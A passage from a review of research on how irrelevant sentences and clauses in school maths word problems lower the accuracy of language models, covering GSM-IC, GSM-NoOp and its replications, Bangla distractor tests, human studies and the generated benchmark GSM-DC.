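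Even so, chain-of-thought prompting solved only 80.7% of the variants with off-topic sentences, compared with 95% of the original problems. It is hard to say how much of that drop comes from the numbers in those sentences, because GSM-IC has no matching set of sentences without numbers.

Wrong answers don't always use the irrelevant number. In one variant, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, and her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. Maria's soap for a year costs $48. The least-to-most solution used the 10 and got $960. The chain-of-thought solution didn't use the 10, but it left out the fact that each bar lasts two months and got 8 × 12 = 96. The extra sentence apparently caused this omission.

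### Remedies for distraction

Besides voting, Shi and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One added an instruction that included the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The other added a distractor to the worked example, which asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together. The new version also mentions that Liz has 4 peaches, which the solution does not use. The table shows micro accuracy for code-davinci-002, with macro accuracy in brackets.

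| Remedy | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% (6%) | 77.5% (18%) | 54.4% (5%) |
| Instruction | 77.8% (15%) | 80.6% (25%) | 56.7% (6%) |
| Distractor in the example | 76.8% (14%) | 80.7% (28%) | 62.2% (9%) |
| Instruction and distractor | 78.1% (17%) | 82.8% (28%) | 63.2% (12%) |
| Majority vote of 20 | 88.1% (30%) | 93.4% (45%) | 74.6% (13%) |

Ordinary school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so training on them may teach a model to use every number it is given. Both changes to the prompt counter this habit, and neither noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems. Distractors lowered the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting by 22.6 points, and the instruction recovered 5.4 of them, about a quarter, so the habit explains only part of the loss.

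Voting helped most but needed 20 times as many answers. Even with voting, the best macro accuracy was 45%, so for more than half of the base problems at least one distractor still led to a wrong answer.

A prompt that raises accuracy on ordinary problems can lower it on problems with distractors. Shi and colleagues compared their single worked example with a set of four longer ones, which raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. On variants that need more than two steps, with the instruction included, the four examples lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the examples.

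Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information also raised accuracy by 1 to 2.6 points on questions about reports of American football games. These reports naturally contain many yardages that a given question doesn't need.

### Reasoning models and distractors in Bangla

The models tested on GSM-IC predate reasoning models. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) tested both reasoning and non-reasoning models on Bangla versions of two sets of school maths problems, MGSM (250 problems) and MSVAMP (1,000 problems). Every distractor was related to something in the problem, rather than being a random sentence. The last column of the table gives the range of error rates across groups of models.

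| Type of distractor | What it adds | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related entity | The same kind of object, but belonging to someone else | Jean's sister has 18 lollipops | 46–94% |
| Orthogonal attribute | Another property of something in the problem | The time a walk takes, when the question is about distance | 24–81% |
| Null-effect event | Something that somebody planned or imagined but that didn't happen | A friend wanted to buy 3 dozen eggs but didn't | 27–86% |

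GPT-4.1 and one native Bangla speaker checked that the answers had not changed, which left 3,685 altered problems. These contain an average of 2.7 distractors each, whereas GSM-IC adds one, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. To separate the effect of the number of distractors from the effect of how distracting each one is, researchers need a more controlled benchmark, such as the one in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

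Al Nazi and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The ordinary models got five worked examples with a chain of thought. The table shows the accuracy of five of the seven models before and after adding the distractors.

| Model | Kind | MGSM | MSVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 38.4% → 13.7% | 53.7% → 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Ordinary | 54.8% → 26.3% | 60.7% → 28.8% |
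| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 76.8% → 54.3% | 72.3% → 48.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | Reasoning | 82.8% → 62.9% | 78.2% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 88.0% → 70.5% | 81.1% → 66.9% |

The largest drop was 40.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 3B on MSVAMP. The two reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points. Drops in points can mislead when models start from different accuracies. One ordinary model lost only 3.2 points on MGSM, but it had solved just 26.4% of the original problems. Gemma 3 4B kept a little under half of its original accuracy, while Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model of the same size, kept 76% to 81%. The two also have different makers and training data, so extended reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

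If judging each distractor counts as one more step that can go wrong, the MSVAMP results imply that Qwen3 8B misjudged about 7% of distractors and Gemma 3 12B about 14%. Those rates are plausible for models this small working in a language that makes up little of their training text, but confirming them would require testing the models on each distractor separately.

### What the longer reasoning was spent on

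The reasoning models wrote about 3,100 tokens per problem, roughly five times as many as the ordinary models. Distractors also made them write more. Qwen3 8B's average on MSVAMP rose from about 1,800 tokens to 3,500, although the number of required steps stayed the same.

One published response gives an idea of where the tokens went. In the problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2, and packs the rest in bags of 2, so the correct answer is 14 bags. The distractors are 50 lollipops on sale in a shop, her sister's 18, and a friend who eats 3 a day. Qwen3 8B checked several times whether the shop's lollipops were Jean's and correctly left them out. It also noted that the friend's habit was no use without a number of days. It then counted the sister's 18 as Jean's, called this a guess, and answered 23. Gemma 3 12B, in a much shorter response, left out the friend but added both the shop's lollipops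 and the sister's, and answered 48.

Qwen3 8B's reasoning addressed relevance and went through the possibilities at length, but got one of three wrong. That fits neither a careless mistake nor a habit of using every number regardless of relevance.

Some of the reasoning models' failures may come from the test itself. Al Nazi and colleagues capped the models' output at 7,168 tokens, and in another published example Qwen3 8B reached the cap without giving an answer. The distractors were walking times, but the model got stuck on the rest of the problem. In the English translation, Pancho walks 20 miles a day and, "except for weekends", 10 miles. The expected answer of 120 miles a week requires the opposite, that he walks 10 miles a day only on weekends. Qwen3 8B identified the contradiction and repeatedly returned to it.

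### Labelling the distractors

Al Nazi and colleagues also found that a model can become more resistant to distractors without writing more. In their method, the model lists every quantity in the problem, labels each as relevant or as a distractor, and specifies how to combine the relevant ones, instead of writing out its reasoning in sentences. A separate program then does the arithmetic.

The fairest comparison uses the same model, Gemma 3 12B, without further training. Adding distractors to MSVAMP problems lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 48.7% with a chain of thought, and from 74.2% to 61.1% with labelled lists, which used half as many tokens. On MGSM, the lists did more harm than good, because they lowered accuracy on the original problems by 16 points. The model apparently needed practice with the format. After training on about 6,000 problems without added distractors, it reached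 64.0% on the altered MGSM problems and 66.8% on the altered MSVAMP ones. These scores are close to Qwen3 8B's, and Gemma used about a ninth as many tokens.

Part of the improvement comes from the labels. Al Nazi and colleagues trained another version of the model on the same lists without labels. It did about as well on the original MSVAMP problems but 5 percentage points worse on the altered ones (60.4% against 65.4%). Having to label each quantity as relevant or irrelevant seems to make a model less likely to use an irrelevant one in the calculation. Some of what reasoning models gain by generating thousands of tokens may come from deciding which quantities are relevant, which can be done in a few tokens.

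### Larger models, and the effect of language

An earlier test in Bangla used stronger models but is weaker evidence about chains of thought. Its prompt asked for only the answer, without explanation, so the models had no visible chain of thought. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *BanglaMATH*, took 60 problems from school materials for grades 6 to 8 and wrote four versions of each, with one to four distractors. With two distractors, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 both lost about 20% of their accuracy, which is at most a dozen more wrong answers out of 60. With more than two, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell further than Gemini's.

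The published responses also raise the possibility that the models saw the versions of a problem one after another in the same conversation. In one problem, Mintu has 10 toy cars and Sentu has 14. The first distractor adds that they have fewer than 25 between them, which is true and doesn't affect the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer to 6 and 10, which doesn't fit the rest of the problem, and kept this wrong answer when the next sentences gave the price of a car and the hours of play, though it dismissed both as irrelevant. DeepSeek-V3 referred to "the previous answer". If the models did see the versions in one conversation, a mistake on the version with one distractor could carry over to the versions with two, three and four, and the decline would be weak evidence that adding distractors lowers accuracy.

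The language of a problem also affects accuracy. When Prama and colleagues translated the 60 original problems into English, both models improved by about 6.5%. Al Nazi and colleagues did not test their distractors in English. A model that is worse at understanding a sentence may also be worse at telling whether it matters, so the drops may not be the same size in English. They may also differ between models with a few billion parameters and the leading ones.

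### A sentence about cats

Irrelevant sentences in English can also cause large reasoning models to make errors. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for short irrelevant texts that cause errors when added to any maths problem. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they used GPT-4o to help generate candidate sentences and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model, while another model judged the results. They then tried the most effective sentences on stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

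One of these sentences is "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives." *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that adding it to a problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. A sentence can therefore distract a model even if it contains no number and is unrelated to the problem.

The paper also reports that the chance of an error rose by more than 300% for DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its solutions. Literally, that means more than four times as many errors, though The Decoder describes it as a tripling. The multiple depends heavily on the original error rate. If a model errs on 2% of problems, tripling its errors lowers its accuracy from 98% to 94%. In GSM-IC, adding a single sentence raised the error rate of code-davinci-002 with a chain of thought from 5% to 27.6%, more than five times the original rate.

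An automated search for the most harmful sentences measures the worst case, and an ordinary irrelevant remark may lower accuracy much less. Longer stretches of irrelevant text can be harmful without such a search, however. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that even random documents, not chosen to mislead, sharply lowered the accuracy of strong reasoning models. Its benchmark is not about school maths, and whole documents also make the text much longer, so the result can't be attributed to irrelevance alone. Training models with a reward for identifying the helpful information improved accuracy both with and without the noise.

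## Clauses that look relevant, and whether they are irrelevant

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested distractors that seem more relevant to a maths problem than, say, a fact about sleeping cats. They created GSM-NoOp by adding NoOp clauses, which look as if they call for an operation, to their GSM-Symbolic problems. For the stronger models, this lowered accuracy more than adding real steps did. The main objection to the test is that some of the clauses may be relevant.

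### Five small kiwis

In the best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? He picked 88 on Sunday, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models tended to turn statements into operations in this way. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, regardless of the context. The table shows six models' scores with and without a NoOp clause. The last column repeats their scores on problems with two added clauses that do require extra steps.

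| Model | No added clause | NoOp clause | Share kept | Two clauses that add steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 22% | 37.5% |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 34% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 59% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 66% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 70% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 83% | 94.0% |

All six models scored lower when a problem had one extra clause that added no steps than when it had two extra clauses that added steps. If deciding whether the clause matters counts as one more step, GPT-4o got that step wrong about a third of the time and o1-preview about a sixth of the time. These drops are much too large to be affected by the statistical dispute over GSM-Symbolic's new numbers.

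The paper's summary reports drops of "up to 65%". This figure is for Phi-3-mini, but it doesn't match the table, where adding the clause to the same problems lowered the model's accuracy by 62.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 78%. The 65 seems to come from subtracting the model's score with the clause from its score on the full GSM8K test set (83.7 − 18.0 = 65.7). If so, it is a difference in percentage points from a larger set of 1,319 problems, and about 3 of those points are unrelated to the clause.

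Mirzadeh and colleagues also observe that newer models declined more than older ones. This is partly because the older models had less accuracy to lose. Mistral-7B-v0.1 lost only 25 points, from 41.1% to 16.2%, but that was 61% of its accuracy, while GPT-4o lost 34% of its accuracy. Some of the lower scores may also contain errors like those in the GSM-Symbolic results, because the plain versions of Gemma-7B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B again have the same scores and spreads as their instruction-trained versions.

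### Worked examples that did not help

The standard prompt contained eight ordinary GSM8K examples and nothing to indicate that a question might include useless information, so Mirzadeh and colleagues tried two other sets of examples.

In one test, the eight examples were versions of the problem the model had to solve, each showing the correct steps. They differed from the target problem only in their numbers and in lacking the NoOp clause. Accuracy stayed within a standard deviation of the earlier result.

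The other test used as examples eight different NoOp problems, whose correct solutions ignore the clause. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

The first test had exceptions: some models that were much weaker on ordinary problems did far better on NoOp problems after seeing eight versions of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this very notable but don't explain it. These models may have copied the steps from the examples and changed the numbers. That would produce the right answer without judging whether the clause was relevant, so the higher scores aren't good evidence of understanding.

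This possibility also makes it harder to explain the stronger models' failure as simple pattern matching. A model that repeated the steps of the most similar problem it had seen would have found the right steps eight times in its prompt. The stronger models apparently departed from those steps because the ninth problem contained something new. A human reader might do the same, since a detail that appears only in the ninth version can look deliberate.

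Failures on the second test are harder to excuse this way, because its worked examples show that such details don't affect the answer. But the paper describes results for only two small models. In GSM-IC, a distractor in the worked example did raise accuracy somewhat.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that examples and fine-tuning cannot easily fix the problem, but Anantheswaran et al. (2025) had some success with fine-tuning in *Cutting Through the Noise*. In their tests, irrelevant numbers reduced accuracy by an average of about 26% relative to the original accuracy. Training Qwen-2 and Mistral models on problems with such numbers improved performance by about 8%.

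### The argument for pattern matching

The wrong kiwi answers look more like a learned pattern than random errors, because o1-mini and Llama3-8B, models from different companies, made the same subtraction.

Anyone who understands counting knows that a small kiwi is still one kiwi. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models subtracted because similar training problems required subtraction after phrases like "but five of them". A model with this habit would do very well on ordinary school problems, where every number has a use, so its high score wouldn't show whether it understood why it was subtracting. A NoOp clause distinguishes the habit from understanding because it includes such a phrase without giving any reason for the operation.

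The results for o1-preview, a reasoning model, strengthen this argument. Its accuracy held up well when two added clauses required extra steps, but fell 15 points when one added clause required none. If extended reasoning led the model to understand what the quantities mean, it should have been able to ignore a clause like this.

### The cooperative reader

The argument assumes that a competent reader would ignore the clause, but in ordinary conversation people take such remarks into account. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect a speaker to cooperate, which includes saying only what is relevant. If a friend mentions that five kiwis were small and then asks how many there are, the listener may reasonably suppose that the small ones are a special case.

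*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post from the month GSM-NoOp appeared, made this objection to the kiwi problem. If a well-meaning friend asked the question, the blogger would leave out the five small kiwis, assuming that a proper kiwi has to be a certain size. In the blogger's view, people learn to suspect a trick only through years of school tests. The blogger then gave the problem to a free version of ChatGPT, saying that it came from an intelligence test and that such tests can include irrelevant information meant to mislead. ChatGPT called the remark about size irrelevant and answered 190.

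This is one response to one problem, and the post doesn't include ChatGPT's answer without the warning. The warning also gives away most of the solution. Still, the response shows that at least one model of the time could tell that the clause didn't affect the count once it knew what kind of question it was. A model that only linked phrases to operations should have found that harder. A general instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped code-davinci-002 less on GSM-IC.

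*Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024) argues more broadly that the maths people write is a form of communication. On that view, a model trained on human writing should learn that writers mention things for a reason. The same expectation that causes its mistake on the kiwi problem would help it answer a sincere but badly worded question.

GSM-IC raises this difficulty much less. When Shi and colleagues wrote on-topic sentences, they took care with things that people might share, such as a family's money, and made sure that the new sentence did not change the amount available. Readers would hardly be tempted to treat the off-topic sentences as relevant. *DIMSUM* (2025), which studies how the clauses of a maths problem relate to one another, observes that a sentence about a brother's shoe size is unconnected to the rest of the story and makes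 the text awkward.

A plainly irrelevant distractor tends to stick out, but one that fits smoothly into the story gives the reader a reason to use it. The NoOp clauses are meant to fit smoothly, so we have to check each problem to see whether its clause is also irrelevant.

### Judging the printed problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues print three NoOp problems with wrong answers from models. The kiwi problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the literal answer is clearly 190. Subtracting the five small ones is an error, though the wording encourages it, since "but" suggests that they are an exception. "A bit smaller than average" would describe many kiwis in any normal harvest, so it is a poor reason to exclude five of them. Neither model's answer included an assumption about size, and o1-mini simply wrote that the five had to be subtracted.

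In the second problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. How much should he pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year"? The prices given are current, so he should pay $291. o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90.

o1-preview's answer of $261.90 is clearly a mistake. The model lowered the listed prices, labelled the results as last year's prices, and added them up. That gives what Liam would have paid a year ago, but the question asks what he should pay now. The phrase "assuming that" wrongly suggests that the answer depends on inflation, but no sensible interpretation gives $261.90. A reader who mistook the listed prices for last year's would have to raise them, to about $323.

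In the third problem, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3, and someone buys 10 of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer is going to give away 3 loaves and 2 muffins. Giving items away doesn't change what they cost, so the literal answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items, compared 7 loaves at $63 with 8 muffins at $24, and answered $39.

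This is the most ambiguous of the three. The question makes its answer conditional on the donation, which matters only if the total covers just the food that "we" keep. o1-mini's output described its calculation as the cost of what the buyers were "actually keeping", which is $39. A teacher might mark that answer wrong because it isn't quite what the question asks, but the interpretation is coherent and a pupil could reasonably defend it.

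So one of the three answers is plainly wrong, one is wrong but understandable, and one is defensible. Three examples chosen for illustration can't show how common each type is in the whole test, and other researchers can't check because the rest of GSM-NoOp isn't public. Mirzadeh and colleagues state on Apple's website that the generated datasets are available, but two groups that wanted to use GSM-NoOp report that it was never released, and each had to write its own version.

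### A replication with audited clauses

One of these replications, run in March 2026 and posted on an online forum, tested the ambiguity objection. The replicators took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each of the 100 templates. They showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the three printed NoOp problems as a guide and had it write an irrelevant but plausible clause for each of the 1,000. After they dropped malformed results, 945 remained.

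They then had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, label every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. For the main analysis they kept only the clauses that GPT-5.5 labeled truly irrelevant, which left 117 of the 945, or 12%. Benjamin Sturgeon has published the audited problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, again with eight worked examples from GSM8K. On the unfiltered problems, they found almost the same drop as in the original paper. On the 117 audited problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that models use the added details because it is reasonable to think the details matter.

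GPT-4o's result is the most useful of the three because the replicators tested the version that was current when the original paper came out, so later progress in AI can't explain why the drop disappeared. The same model lost 32 points in 2024 but almost nothing when the clauses were different, so an irrelevant clause was not enough by itself to cause the drop.

With only 117 problems, the test can't rule out a small drop. At about 95% accuracy, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, and somewhat larger because several problems share a template. But a drop as large as GPT-4o's original 32 points would have been obvious.

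The filter is a bigger concern. The two auditing models often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus would have kept 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The replicators report that the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the result doesn't depend on the stricter auditor. But this means the errors were concentrated in the rejected problems. If accuracy fell by about 32 points overall and hardly at all on the 36% that Opus accepted, GPT-4o must have lost around 50 points on the rest.

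Some of the clauses were rightly rejected. In one, officials later reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. This would normally change his points total, so the supposedly correct answer was probably wrong. Two others look harmless. One gives the sale price of some items last month, and the other gives the weight that the same bags contained last season. A careful reader would use the current price and weight. These clauses resemble the one about Liam's school supplies, where o1-preview made a clear mistake. A filter that removes them may remove fair problems that models get wrong.

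The audit may also be circular. If language models share a tendency to treat certain details as relevant, an auditing model will label those details ambiguous, and the models under test will use them in their calculations. The problems that pass the filter are then the ones that language models find easy. This shared weakness would produce a close match between the labels and the errors, which the replicators take as evidence that the models were reacting reasonably to ambiguity. Only human judges could tell which explanation is correct.

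Some of the clauses that passed the filter were not trivial, though. One describes a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, models commonly turned discounts into multiplications whatever the context, so this clause should have been likely to mislead them. In another, a worker took three unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later total.

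In the replication, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses, audited them and took the test. It might recognise its own distractors more easily than someone else's, which makes its score less informative but can't account for GPT-4o's result. Scoring was also crude, because the replicators counted only the last number in each response. A model that answered 190 and then added that the total would be 185 without the small kiwis would get no credit. The replication has not been peer reviewed.

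### A replication with hand-picked clauses

In a later replication, Qu and Gomes (2026) had the opposite aim and wanted clauses that were not easy to ignore. Their paper, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, mainly studies what happens inside a model, but they first needed NoOp problems. For each GSM-Symbolic template, Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses, and the researchers selected one by hand that left the correct calculation unchanged and was plausible enough to distract. They then filled in different names and numbers and checked a random sample.

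They also wrote two kinds of filler as long as the NoOp clause. One contains the same number in a harmless description, and the other contains no digits. The table shows how many points of accuracy three open models from 2024 lost when writing a chain of thought. It includes the *GSM-Symbolic* problems with one real clause added.

| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
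| Filler without digits | 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Filler with the same number | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Clause that adds a step | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| NoOp clause | 17 | 30 | 16 |

This separates three possible causes that earlier tests had mixed together. The extra text alone made almost no difference. An irrelevant number lowered accuracy by a few points even in a harmless description, an effect that GSM-IC couldn't isolate. A clause that made the same number look relevant lowered accuracy three to seven times as much. As in GSM-IC, the drop depended mostly on what the added text meant.

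That result fits both explanations, because a cooperative reader responds to meaning, and so does a model that has learned to subtract whenever a phrase sets some items apart. But it rules out a cruder kind of pattern matching, in which the model uses every extra number in its calculation.

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, and at least 720 of its roughly 1,100 wrong answers mentioned the clause's number in the reasoning. Gemma-2-9B fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. In the original test, the instruction-trained Gemma2-9B lost nearly twice as many points, falling from 79.1% to 22.3%. Clearer clauses may explain the smaller drop in Qu and Gomes's test, but their prompts were also different, since they gave no worked examples.

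They also tested the models without a chain of thought. Llama-3.3-70B solved 24.1% of the ordinary problems and 14.0% of those with a NoOp clause, so it kept 58% of its accuracy, compared with 82% when it wrote out its steps. Gemma-2-9B kept 50% without a chain of thought and 65% with one. Writing out the steps seems to reduce the loss in accuracy from these clauses, but a large part of it remains.

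The two replications disagree about how much a truly irrelevant clause lowers accuracy. The forum replication found almost no drop, while Qu and Gomes found a drop of 16 to 30 points. They tested different models, but GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B have about the same accuracy on ordinary problems, so general ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A more likely cause is how they chose the clauses. The forum replicators discarded any clause that a model flagged as possibly relevant, which favours clauses that are easy to ignore. Qu and Gomes looked for clauses that were hard to ignore, which favours ambiguous ones, and they did not ask independent readers whether the answer was still clear. The drop from clauses that are hard to ignore but clearly irrelevant is probably between the two results, but neither replication measures it.

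Neither covers the strongest reasoning models of late 2026. The 2024 result for o1-preview is still the main evidence on reasoning models from the original test, and o1-preview plainly got one of the three printed problems wrong.

Mirzadeh and colleagues have since added an appendix answering their critics on the statistics, but it doesn't discuss whether the NoOp clauses are ambiguous.

### Irrelevant and impossible problems given to people

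In the appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that human performance varies, but believe that the variation is extremely small on simple school problems, especially when people have paper to write on. They did not test any people.

Educational psychologists have studied irrelevant information in word problems for decades. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites two of their studies. Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs examined which cognitive and language skills predict success on problems with and without irrelevant information. Pasolunghi and colleagues studied irrelevant information that intrudes on the working memory of children who are poor at solving problems. Useless numbers thus distract people too, some more than others, and a child's distraction can reflect limited memory or reading skill as well as a poor grasp of arithmetic.

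A more extreme test uses a problem that has no answer, such as "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Many primary-school children reply that he is 36. Researchers in mathematics education have used problems like this since about 1980. They usually attribute the result to schooling, which teaches children to expect that every maths problem has an answer and that they can find it by doing something with the numbers.

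These children surely know that a man's age doesn't depend on his cargo, but they don't use that knowledge because the setting leads them to calculate. A model that subtracts five small kiwis could be in the same position, so the mistake doesn't prove that it lacks the concept of counting. Still, teachers regard answering 36 to the captain's age problem as a sign that a child has stopped trying to make sense of the question, and a model with the same habit has the same fault. Unlike a cooperative reader, neither thinks about why the detail is there.

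Models, including reasoning models, also give answers to problems that make no sense. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, also reports a test of five models. OpenAI's o3 performed best on ordinary problems, giving an acceptable answer in all 240 attempts at 48 problems from that field. Yet it solved 29% of the nonsensical problems as if they were normal. Across all five models, only about a third of the responses to nonsensical problems were refusals to answer. In others, the models pointed out the difficulty, or dealt with it and then answered, as GPT-5 did in 24% of cases with subtler problems. The o3 results suggest that extended reasoning had not reliably taught the model to check whether a calculation makes sense, even though it could do any calculation a school problem requires. The prompt may have contributed, since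 it was designed to reflect what pupils know when they meet such problems in class or as homework, where problems normally have answers.

Nobody appears to have published a test of NoOp problems on people. Such a test would be cheap and could supply the human judgement that both replications lack. Researchers could give the same problems to adults and pupils, and warn half of them that some details may be irrelevant. If most adults answer 185 without the warning and 190 with it, the kiwi problem measures conversational habits. If nearly all answer 190 either way, GPT-4o's 32-point loss would be much harder to excuse.

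## Varying steps and distractors together in generated problems

Researchers disagree about the NoOp clauses because somebody has to judge whether each one is irrelevant. A program that generates maths problems avoids this, since it can work out the answer without using the added quantities. It can also vary the number of required steps and distractors separately, so researchers can check whether distractors reduce accuracy more in longer problems. Yang and colleagues built such a test, GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), in May 2025. Zhou and colleagues had built GSM-∞ on the same principle a few months earlier.

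### From a graph to a word problem

Like GSM-∞, the GSM-DC program starts with a graph whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can list each quantity after everything it depends on. It then picks out the quantities needed for the answer, which form the solution path.

The program adds distractors that may depend on quantities in the solution path, but nothing in the solution path may depend on a distractor. The answer stays the same however many distractors it adds. Finally, the program turns each quantity into a sentence, using vocabulary and sentence patterns from an earlier generator called iGSM, and shuffles the sentences.

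The main example in the paper is about supermarkets. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has.

| Sentence, slightly reworded | Role |
|---|---|
| The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets | Needed |
| The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets | Distractor that depends on nothing |
| The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets | Needed |
| The Arts Campus has as many Seafood Supermarkets as the Zion Markets, T&T Supermarkets and Meat Markets above and below put together | Distractor that depends on the solution path |
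| The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets | Needed |

The Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so the Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so the expected answer is 1.

The solution never uses the seafood sentence, even though that sentence mentions every quantity in the solution, including the one in the question. Unlike the remark about small kiwis, the sentence gives a cooperative reader no reason to change the answer, so the ambiguity objection is weak here.

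### Two models that each lost 24 points

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The models were Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt included five worked examples and a background passage that described how the quantities relate.

All six models became less accurate as the number of distractors grew. The table gives the results for two of them on five-step problems. The score is step accuracy, which requires every step of the written solution to be right.

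| Model | 1 distractor | 15 distractors | Points lost | Share kept | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% | 24 | 44% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% | 24 | 8% | 1.3 times |

With 100 problems per condition, each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain either drop. Both models lost the same number of points. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4.1's decline steeper because it kept a smaller share of its accuracy, but Grok-3-Beta's errors grew by a larger factor.

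The labelled number of steps is also inexact. One printed problem labelled as having two operations only requires reading off a 3 and adding 1, while another with the same label requires an addition, a subtraction and a multiplication.

### Why final answers held up better

GSM-DC gives each response three pass-or-fail scores. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities the response has already defined. Path accuracy requires the response to include every dependency the solution needs and no unnecessary quantities, whatever values it computes. Final-answer accuracy requires only that the last number be correct.

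Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as a looser version of step accuracy, so a response with an unnecessary quantity should fail both. Suppose a model correctly works out the Meat Markets but also writes a line about the Engineering Campus. The extra line doesn't affect the answer, but the response still fails on two of the three scores. With more distractors, a model has more chances to write such a line.

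Final-answer accuracy was much higher than step accuracy for all the models, so GPT-4.1's step accuracy of 2% doesn't mean that it got 98% of the questions wrong. In the plots, Grok-3-Beta's final-answer accuracy stays above 50% throughout. The smallest Llama model never reaches 10% on step accuracy, but about 30% to 50% of its final answers are right. Guessing also raises final-answer accuracy, because arithmetic modulo 5 has only five possible answers, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

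Yang and colleagues attribute the high final-answer scores to the strict format that models picked up from the worked examples. A consistent format helps a program find the final answer but can't make it right. Final-answer accuracy still fell as distractors increased, so the distractors caused wrong answers as well as extra lines.

### Remainders and salamanders

Yang and colleagues chose arithmetic modulo 5 to avoid mistakes with large numbers, but it causes other mistakes. In one failure they print, GPT-4o-mini selected all the right quantities but then calculated 3 − 4 as 0. The correct answer is 4, because −1 is equivalent to 4 modulo 5. The prompt illustrates modular arithmetic with five sample additions and multiplications, but no subtractions.

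Such slips can't be the main reason for the low step scores. Path accuracy ignores arithmetic, and it was low as well.

The wording may matter more. GSM-DC has ungrammatical questions such as "How many Meat Market does Arts Campus have?", and in the background passage of its printed test prompt, a newt in a snail shelter "can have" a fire salamander. The instructions in that prompt describe schools, classrooms and backpacks, while the problem is about zoos, enclosures and animals. GSM-DC also keeps possessives, which Zhou and colleagues found by trial and error can mislead models. GSM-∞ therefore uses "Penguin in South Zoo" instead of "South Zoo's Penguin".

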